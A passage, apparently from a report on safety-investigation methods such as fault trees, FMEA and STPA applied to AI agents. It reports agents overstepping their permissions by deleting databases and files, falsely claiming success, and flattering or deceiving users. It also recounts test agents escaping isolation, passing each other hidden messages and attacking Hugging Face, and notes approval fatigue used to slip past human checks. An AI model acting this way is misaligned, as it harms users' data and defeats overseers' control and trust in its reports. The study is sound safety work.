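| Did it quickly regain control? | Yes, the reactor shut down within about two minutes |
| Did the accident stay within one part of the system? | No, fission products spread beyond the fuel |
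| Were the consequences familiar? | No, the fuel melted |
| Were they in proportion to the initial event? | No, a displaced latch led to more than two years without the reactor |

The first three questions concern tractability, and the last three concern coupling. These answers suggest a tractable, tightly coupled system, so MTO would have suited the NIST accident, and STAMP or FRAM would not have been required. But investigators have to choose a method early, when they know least. On the morning of 3 February 2021 nobody had yet seen the loose element, and a team unaware of the earlier unlatchings might have answered no to the first question.

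The classification also isn't neutral. Two people judged where each method belongs, and one of them, Hollnagel, developed two of the methods, FRAM and CREAM. The idea of matching the effort to the accident is still sound.

### Do systemic methods find more?

In 2008 Hollnagel and Speziali observed that people very rarely investigate the same accident in more than one way, and that even when they do, there is no obvious independent standard for judging the findings. A CAST analysis will usually list more causes than an HPES analysis because it covers more people, but this doesn't show that the extra causes mattered.

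Rankings don't settle the matter either. In 1985 Ludwig Benner rated 17 investigation methods that US agencies were using, and Hollnagel and Speziali report that MORT and fault tree analysis were among his top three. His ranking predates STAMP and FRAM, and it depended on his own criteria.

Researchers agree more about the effort and expertise the systemic methods require. Hollnagel and Speziali thought STAMP took considerable effort and was suitable only for experienced users, while root cause analysis already had plenty of training material. STAMP was still under development when they assessed it, but Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, still found that a lack of time and knowledge hindered CAST in healthcare. Wong considers CAST more effective than the usual analyses, but this is not an independent verdict because Leveson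 was one of the thesis advisers.

Interest in CAST has nonetheless spread beyond industrial accidents, and SEI's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) extends it to AI incidents. A team without time for a full CAST analysis could add one of its questions to an HPES investigation. After establishing what misled the operators, the investigators would ask what the managers and the regulator had believed about the same check, and what information could have shown them they were wrong.

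## Fault trees and FMEA applied to AI systems

Fault tree analysis and FMEA assume that each part has a specified function, that its failure rate stays roughly constant, that analysts can list the ways it might fail, and that they know which failures depend on each other. All four assumptions are doubtful for a language model used as an agent, deciding which software tools to call and acting on the results. They fit the software and people around the model much better.

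### Harm without a broken part

NIST's fuel latch had one correct position, so its failure is easy to define. A language model has no comparable specification of correct behavior, because people use it for tasks its developers never listed, and the same action can be sensible in one setting and harmful in another.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. One test is based on a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. The model has to fix a bug, and the normal way to check the fix is to run the tests. But the test setup recreates a table in a database that the live site also uses, which wipes 1,206 records. The models wiped the records in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the models lost no records in 15 runs.

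As with the Mars Polar Lander, no component failed. The tests ran as written, and running them was a reasonable step. A fault tree can represent the accident with an AND gate over "the tests use the live database" and "the agent runs the tests", but only if somebody has already thought of that combination.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against using fault trees and FMEA when they analysed coding agents inside a typical AI company. They objected that fault trees trace harm to failed parts and need a clear triggering event, and that FMEA covers parts one at a time. The AND gate above shows that the objection to fault trees is too broad, but it is more convincing for gradual changes, such as reviewers checking a little less carefully every month, because nothing fails at a specific moment.

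The objection that FMEA considers failures one at a time has some experimental support. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in simulated settings with one hazard or several at once. Of the failures under combined hazards, 18.9 per cent appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. A team that considered one hazard at a time could have missed these failures.

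### Lists of failure modes

Microsoft's AI red team published the best-known FMEA of agents, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), in April 2025. Microsoft announced it in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The team interviewed outside developers, tested existing agents, reviewed code and considered designs that nobody had built yet. They list 27 failure modes, ten of which they consider unique to agents. For each one they give the effects, where it is likely to occur and an example, which corresponds to the first columns of an FMEA worksheet, without the ratings.

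The list is useful for raising questions, but its categories overlap. The deletion of the live database could count as "misinterpretation of instructions", "incorrect permissions", "insufficient isolation" or "excessive agency". Two teams could easily classify the same incident differently, and each label suggests a different correction.

Bryan and colleagues wrote that their list was not exhaustive, and a year later Microsoft added seven more modes. According to *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), twelve months of tests had confirmed some predictions, refuted others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. One addition is an attack that uses on-screen text invisible to people but readable by an agent. The first list had no separate entry for agents that operate a screen, which came into wide use only later.

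All seven additions mainly concern attackers, as expected from a team that looks for attacks. But 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected involved no attacker. The most common cause was an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. A company that used only these additions as its checklist would miss most of the incidents that involved no attacker.

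Researchers can also build a list from records of failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises one such list, MAST, which has 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 records of several agents working together. Such a list is closer to what happens in practice but still has gaps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on another set of failed runs. In 45 per cent of them, a provider's content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Neither existing lists nor the method of naming the agent responsible had a category for this. But an engineer doing an ordinary FMEA of the filter would have had to ask what happens when it blocks a reply.

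### Failure rates that go out of date

An agent can act differently under identical conditions, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains, so researchers must repeat the same task to measure how often it fails. Fault trees can handle random failures, such as those of relays, but agents are difficult to model this way because small changes in the conditions can greatly alter their failure rate.

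Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and recorded every action beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code took such actions in 0.0 per cent of runs when the request stated what was allowed and in 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed that statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the program that connected it to its tools. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) likewise found that the same models behaved very differently in different programs.

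The rate also changes with the model version. In the study by Wang and colleagues, five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18 to 33 per cent of runs. On 63 of the rebuilt incidents, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the other five. A rate measured for last year's model or another company's prompt is a poor input for a fault tree. The researchers put the cost of testing one model at $0.54 to $47, so a developer can afford to repeat the measurement for every release.

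These rates are also probably much higher than in everyday use, because Wang and colleagues rebuilt cases that had already gone wrong, and Qu and colleagues kept only tasks that offered an opportunity to overstep. To estimate how often an agent causes harm per working day, a company would also need to know how often its tasks contain such an opportunity.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, conclude that classical risk assessment fits language models poorly without substantial adaptation. They recommend an adaptation called PRA for AI, in which assessors trace paths from a system's abilities to harm, place each risk in a broad band, and record their assumptions. Broad bands overstate what assessors know less than precise probabilities do. The recommendation isn't independent, because one of the paper's co-authors helped develop the framework.

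### The parts around the model

Both techniques still work for the ordinary parts of an agent system. Each of these has a function that an engineer can write down and test:

| Part | Function | A possible failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Allow only what the task needs | They also give access to the live database | List everything they can reach |
| Sandbox, a closed-off computing environment | Keeps the agent away from other systems | A shared service provides a way out | Try to reach the outside |
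| Content filter | Blocks dangerous text | It crashes the run | Submit text that it should block |
| Human approval | Stops actions outside the task | The person approves without reading | Plant harmful requests and count the approvals |

Many real faults are in parts like these. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 software projects. Its recommendations include pinning the versions of software packages and planning for service outages, which would suit almost any program.

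Published fault trees of language-model agents are hard to find. The one below is an illustration. It treats the model as a single basic event and does not try to explain its behaviour:

- Top event: the agent deletes data outside its task (AND gate)
  - M: the model issues the command, 0.17
  - P: the credentials allow it, 1
  - H: the human approver misses it, 0.58

The figure for M is the rate Qu and colleagues measured when there was no statement of what was allowed. The figure for H comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. A language model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these ended up in the final record. The product, 0.17 × 1 × 0.58, is about 0.1, but it only illustrates the calculation because clinicians are not software engineers.

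The tree does show where to intervene. If the credentials prevent the deletion in 999 of 1,000 cases, the result falls to 0.0001, and it would rise only to about 0.0006 even if the model always issued the command. An engineer can rely on this calculation without knowing why the model oversteps.

The approval is less dependable, because M and H may share a cause. If the approver reads only the agent's description of its next action, a misunderstanding in that description can mislead the approver too. Microsoft therefore advises developers to write approval requests from the underlying commands. Its testers got past human approval more consistently than they got past any other control, partly by requesting approval so often that people stopped paying attention.

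### An FMEA row for an unwanted deletion

A task from Qu and colleagues works well as an FMEA example. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two rubbish files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the password file. The three ratings in the row below are invented for illustration, but some have better support than others.

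| Column | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Coding agent that can delete files | Known |
| Function | Removes the files the user wants removed | Known, though the request is vague |
| Failure mode | Also deletes a file outside the task | Observed in tests |
| Effect | The live system's passwords are lost | Known if there is no backup |
| Cause | The request does not state which files are off limits | Tested by adding and removing the statement |
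| Existing control | A person approves each deletion | Known |
| Severity | 9 | Judgement; a trial recovery would show whether the loss is permanent |
| Occurrence | 8 without the statement, 3 with it | The rates are measured, but their conversion into ratings is a guess |
| Detection | 8 | A guess until somebody plants harmful requests |
| Action | The head of engineering limits the agent's credentials to disposable files by a fixed date | |

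The statement reduces the risk priority number from 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. The action priority stays high, as it did for NIST's latch with the same ratings.

The measured rate was zero, but there were too few runs to justify an occurrence rating of 1. The published significance level is consistent with unauthorised actions in 13 of 76 runs without the statement and in none of 76 with it. Zero in 76 is compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent. The rate also includes unauthorised actions other than deletions.

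The detection rating has the weakest support. In tests by Wang and colleagues, asking the user for confirmation prevented all harm, but the user was simulated and approved only what the task required. Real people are less reliable. An agent's report is no substitute for human approval, since *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* found that agents falsely claimed success in 27.4 per cent of runs without added hazards and in 61.4 per cent of runs with several hazards combined.

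Automatic checks can miss failures as well. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant with 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks. A person looking at the output found about 70 per cent of its silent failures, while most of the checks still passed. In the most dangerous cases, the model had turned an error message into a plausible story. This was one system, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere.

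The wording of the failure mode also affects the correction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes deleting the wrong object from using a command that is too broad. Narrower credentials limit the damage from a broad command, but they won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file in a folder where it may delete anything. A team should therefore list the two failures in separate FMEA rows.

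Other published uses of FMEA depend even more on judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training with human feedback teaches a model to deceive its reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. Nobody has measured any of these, and the low chance of detection follows from the definition of deception. The resulting high priority is a reason to investigate, but not evidence that the failure is likely.

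*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses only the severity classes, to sort warnings from an agent that audits financial documents. In 220 runs on artificial documents, its rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking. These counts measure how much work the classes save, but not whether an auditor would have agreed with them. The researchers also planted errors in the documents, but runs with and without these errors looked the same because faults in the connections between the system's parts hid the difference. Engineers would have to repair those faults before they could measure how well anyone detects the agent's mistakes.

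### Checking one model with another

Companies often use a second model to check the first because this is faster and cheaper than human review. Two models with similar training can share a cause of failure, as NIST's two checks do, so the benefit of the second model depends on how often it fails when the first has failed.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured part of this dependence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models and harder questions with more options, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more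 often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

The 60 per cent is not the probability that a checker misses an error, because it covers only the cases in which both models are wrong. Suppose that a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and that a second model with the same error rate answers them as a check. A mistake passes if both give the same wrong answer. The error rate and the 100 in the last row are invented:

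| Assumption | Errors on which the checker is also wrong | Share with the same wrong answer | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong answers | 40 | 33% | 13 |
| Independent errors, measured agreement | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Both models find the same questions hard | 100 | 60% | 60 |

Between four and five times as many errors pass the check with the shared weaknesses as would pass under full independence. The check still catches 140 of the 200 errors, so it is worth having, but a company that assumed independence would badly overestimate its effectiveness.

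Later studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

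These comparisons may overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two unrelated people would agree on them more often than by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. The correction matters for deciding whether two particular models are unusually similar, but not for a company that relies on a checker, because a shared error passes the check whatever caused it.

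It is less clear how far the results apply to actions. Wang and colleagues found that all five of their models acted on the wrong target at similar rates, between 17 and 21 per cent, but the models may not have failed on the same tasks. In cases where the original agent had ignored an explicit rule, two OpenAI models caused no harm, while the other three caused harm in 23 to 30 per cent of runs. A checker from another company might therefore help with some failures and hardly at all with others. There were only eight such cases, each run three times per model, so the results are enough to justify testing particular pairs but not to choose one.

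Shared errors also distort estimates of failure rates. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. If a team uses such a judge to estimate how often its agent fails, its occurrence and detection ratings will probably be too low. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against known correct answers.

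### STPA as an alternative

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the forward-looking counterpart of CAST. Analysts define the losses and draw the control structure as in CAST, then ask how each control action could become unsafe. They don't need a broken part or a failure rate. For the approval of deletions, an illustrative analysis could ask four questions:

- What if nobody has to approve a deletion?
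- What if the person approves a harmful one?
- What if the approval request arrives after the deletion?
- What if one approval remains valid for later deletions?

The last two are easy to miss in an FMEA that has only "human approval fails" as a failure mode.

Before agents became common, Rismani and colleagues assessed both techniques for machine learning in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) and applied them to the development of image generators in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They focused on social and ethical harm, where a broken part is also often the wrong place to start an analysis.

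More recent studies apply STPA to agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to derive rules for a calendar assistant, such as leaving private reasons out of the message about a rescheduled meeting. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with FRAM and another related method. They used public documents to describe a typical AI company and looked for gaps in its controls. In the documents, they found someone who could extend the use of a model, but nobody who could restrict it. A 30-minute monitoring delay could also make a valid stop order come too late. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have unpublished controls and that other analysts would probably find different hazards.

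Like FMEA, STPA has the weakness of depending on the analyst, and on its own it doesn't show which hazard is most likely. Language models can help analysts work through the questions, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found, but they can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to a safety analysis tool that uses language models. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved validation errors.

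## Finding out why a model acted as it did

HPES investigators reconstruct an event from records, walk through the task, interview the people involved, and compare the event with a case in which the work went well. If a language model took the action, each of these steps has a counterpart:

| Step with people | Counterpart with a model | What someone must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from records | Logs of messages, commands and results | What each agent received as well as what it produced |
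| Walk-through | Running the same situation many times | The state of the files and programs just before the action |
| Interview | The model's written reasoning, and questions put to it | The reasoning, and the conversation up to the action |
| Change analysis | Comparing versions of the model or of the software around it | The earlier version, and a list of everything that changed |

HPES investigators start by assuming good intentions, but investigators of a model can't safely assume good or bad intent. *Model Incrimination* points out that an alarming action can result from confusion, which needs a different correction from sabotage.

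### Reading the logs

Logs can show exactly which commands an agent ran and in what order, detail that NIST's investigators lacked for the evening of 4 January. But the logs can be very long, so developers would like a second model to read them and identify the agent and the step that caused the failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, examined 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned each failure into a success. Three experts first did this by hand. They took 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. At best, automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

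Fuller logs help a model trace a failure to the right agent and step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures along with the instructions and messages each agent had received. A model with the full logs identified the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. With only the agents' outputs and no description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent.

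The cause of a failure is harder to find in a long run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights, and a later check corrected a different sum but not this one. The decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. The best existing method found it in 13.2 per cent of cases, and the researchers' own method found it in 24.1 per cent.

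People also disagree about these failures. Two annotators examining the same run chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 per cent of comparisons. A model may therefore score low partly because the question has no clear answer.

The answer also depends on how the decisive failure is defined. Chen and colleagues assign it to a later agent if that agent was responsible for catching the mistake and failed to. Zhang, Feng and colleagues choose the step that introduced the mistake. Under the first rule, the decisive failure at NIST would be the evening crew's latch check. Under the second, it would be the day shift's height check, which probably knocked the latch loose. Either answer alone would leave out something NIST needed to correct.

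Some test scores are also misleading. Researchers often create failures by inserting an error into a run, so that they know where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 such runs, in which GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the inserted error 56 to 59 per cent of the time. A simple program that processed the words of one step at a time found it in all 311. The program could not check a statement against earlier ones, so it must have detected the style of the inserted text.

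In a second collection, a similar program found 65.7 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of inserted errors and 54.5 per cent of natural ones. A company choosing an attribution tool should therefore test it on natural failures, preferably from its own systems.

Even an inexact answer could help a person decide where to start reading. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a method that reads the log step by step found the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of the 184 original failures, and came within three steps in 59 to 61 per cent. But those logs average only about 22 steps, so the seven-step window that counts as "within three steps" covers almost a third of the average log.

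Identifying the right agent is easier than identifying the right step, and doesn't show that the model understood the failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the right agent in 59.77 per cent of one group of runs and the right step in 6.90 per cent.

### Running the situation again

A log shows which events came before an action, but not whether they caused it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who makes such a causal claim should test it. To do so, the investigator restores the situation just before the action, changes only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and lets the agent continue.

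A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so investigators have to repeat both the original situation and the changed one many times and compare how often the action occurs. A walk-through with a human operator can't provide such a rate, because the operator remembers earlier attempts.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, used this method on the model Kimi K2.5. They asked it to improve an email to investors. Among the company's files was a legal review, which revealed that the main customer was using the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model often added a warning to the email, although nobody had asked for one:

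| Change to the situation | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| A harmless legal review | 0% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several suspected reasons removed together | About 3% |

The ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single factor, but the recipient also mattered. The model disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of runs when the email went to the company's board, 23 per cent when it went to a regulator and 11 per cent when it went to landlords. Ethical concern alone should have led the model to warn a regulator more often, so Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake also played a part.

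Some influences appeared only when the researchers combined several changes. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate once they had removed several other reasons. Investigators who test one cause at a time can miss such influences, just as an FMEA team can miss a combination of failures.

Aditya and Gerson consider such experiments their most effective way to test an explanation, but warn that it is hard to know what an edit changes. For example, removing the ethical passages from a legal review may also make the company look like a safer investment.

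The number of repetitions limits what investigators can conclude. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) generated 30 responses to each version of a prompt. If the true rate is 50 per cent for both versions, two sets of 30 can easily differ by up to 25 percentage points by chance. Thirty responses are therefore enough to detect a strong cause but not a weak one. They are far too few for a rare failure, since an action that never occurs in 30 runs could still have a true rate of almost 10 per cent.

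Investigators also have to restore the original situation accurately, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp found is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from the saved copies. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

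The saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved this too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem because they all shared it, much as NIST's two checks shared a cause of failure. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final score was the same in every case, so it is unclear how much differences between the copies and the original run would distort a real investigation.

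Exact repetition may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers, but investigators can still compare rates if the company keeps the same version available.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Hindsight can't distort this reasoning as it can an interview, because the model writes it before anyone knows the outcome. But it doesn't necessarily include what caused the action. In the email experiment, Kimi K2.5's reasoning contained many reasons at once, and the ethical one, which had the largest measured effect, was not the most common.

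Aditya and Gerson read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the situation. They also investigated a case in which another model, DeepSeek R1, deceived its user. Their experiments suggested that R1 was staying consistent with what appeared to be its own earlier behaviour in the conversation, which the researchers had constructed.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single piece of written reasoning can't establish causes, because the model could have written many others. They keep the reasoning up to a certain point and generate the rest again many times. If few continuations lead to the harmful action before a particular sentence is included, but most do afterwards, investigators know which part of the reasoning to examine. In a later presentation, Macar and colleagues say that written reasoning isn't always faithful but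 can still reveal a lot.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Investigators may therefore be less able to rely on a model's reasoning as evidence in future.

### Questions put to the model

Investigators can also ask a model why it did something. A language model normally has no memory of the event beyond the text it is given, so its answer is an interpretation of the log and can be wrong in the same ways as a person's.

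A model reviewing its own log may also be too lenient. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. This raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who wants a model to criticise its own log might therefore get better results by presenting the log as someone else's work.

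Questioning a model has two advantages over interviewing a person. Investigators can return to the moment before the action and ask what the model expects to happen, so the outcome doesn't influence its answer. They can also test the model's explanation. If the model attributes its choice to a remark in the prompt, they can delete the remark and run the situation again.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of thousands of such experiments. They tested whether each model could predict if deleting a hint, such as a professor's opinion on the right answer, would change its reply. Both predicted this much better than before the training, although it had included no hints of this kind. Such predictions could help investigators decide which experiment to run first, but they wouldn't replace the experiment.

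The same researchers tested tools that read a model's internal activity. In one case, a model made a mistake in code for generating random numbers. A tool's output suggested that the model was probably generating a number "between min and max", which helped trace the mistake to misleading parameter names. In other cases, the output was irrelevant or misleading. Overall, investigators' assistants given these tools predicted experimental results no better than assistants given only the transcript.

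Most of the behaviours in this test were simple, so the tools may be more useful for complicated ones. But the negative result is more credible because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own safety assessments, and they still recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

### The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o

A developer that has kept an earlier model can run it and the new one on the same inputs, which makes change analysis much more powerful. Nobody can repeat NIST's 2015 refuelling with the old tools and crew. But the results are harder to interpret because a new version usually differs from the old one in many ways at once.

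On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several adjustments, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One adjustment added a reward signal, a score that steers the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

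OpenAI noticed the problem by monitoring early use and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The tests before release had missed the problem for several reasons:

- The standard tests of behaviour looked good, and none of those required for a release measured sycophancy.
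- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI's trials also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would tend to do well on both the reward signal and the trial. This is a common-cause failure, though OpenAI doesn't use the term.

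OpenAI first gave a simpler explanation on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a forum post that reproduces the statement). Three days later it blamed the combination of changes, and said only that each "may have played a part". Restoring the old version showed that the cause was somewhere in the update, but not which changes mattered. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with some of the changes and not others, and there are eight combinations of three changes and 1,024 of ten. It published no such comparison.

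An ASSET investigator would focus instead on the fact that OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but had not made any of this work part of its release process. In ASSET's terms, this was largely a failure of restoration, because people knew about the weakness and had not corrected it.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial phase for volunteers, and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The promise to block releases addresses the decision to release the model despite the testers' doubts, which a new test alone would not. But OpenAI assigned none of these actions to a named person and set no deadlines.

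### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the causes were three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

| Change | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts | Worse answers to 0.8% of its requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | Correct routing, from 4 September |
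| On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on some servers | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September; a new test for unexpected characters |
| On 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), engineers changed how the models select each word | The most probable word sometimes disappeared from the options | Reversed from 4 September; an exact calculation instead of an approximate one |

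Investigators who compared only versions of the model would have missed the cause, because the changes were in the surrounding software. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, after Anthropic made a routine change in how it distributed requests among its servers. The change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but the routing fault was already more than three weeks old, so the timing was misleading too. The month of pump switching at NIST could have misled investigators in the same way.

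Anthropic relied on complaints to discover the faults because its tests were too imprecise. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss it. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and each fault affected only some requests, so the reports looked contradictory. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong, and such limits make even complete logs less useful to investigators.

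The third fault has the longest history. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words.

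The engineers had found a real cause, but correcting it did not stop the problem from recurring. NIST's outside consultants made preventing recurrence one of their tests for a root cause. The workaround was a barrier against a second fault that nobody knew about. Testing the software without the workaround before release might have revealed that fault, but it appeared only in certain configurations and could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

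The corrections differ in strength. The exact calculation removes the faulty shortcut, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the next error. The test for unexpected characters catches a symptom and would have missed both of the other faults. Anthropic also promised to test quality continuously on the systems that serve real users. This could have exposed the routing fault in August, if the tests were sensitive enough to detect a problem that at first affected less than 1% of requests.

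## How AI incidents of 2026 were investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers each investigated. Their accounts are detailed enough to apply the questions from HPES, MORT and ASSET to a real AI incident.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum capability, so it ran the test without some of its usual safeguards and relied on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents from reaching the internet or each other. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

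The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store; a security alert leads responders to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
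| 4–6 July | The store fails under the agents' activity; responders discover the takeover, rebuild the store and block the known weakness |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and within a day agents are online and exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which finally locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
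| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled while dealing with the break-in.

### The investigators and their access

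Hugging Face's investigators could see only their company's side of the incident. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found two flaws in the company's software that the agents had used, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, said that safety restrictions stopped closed language models from processing the attack, so the company used an open model, as ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports.

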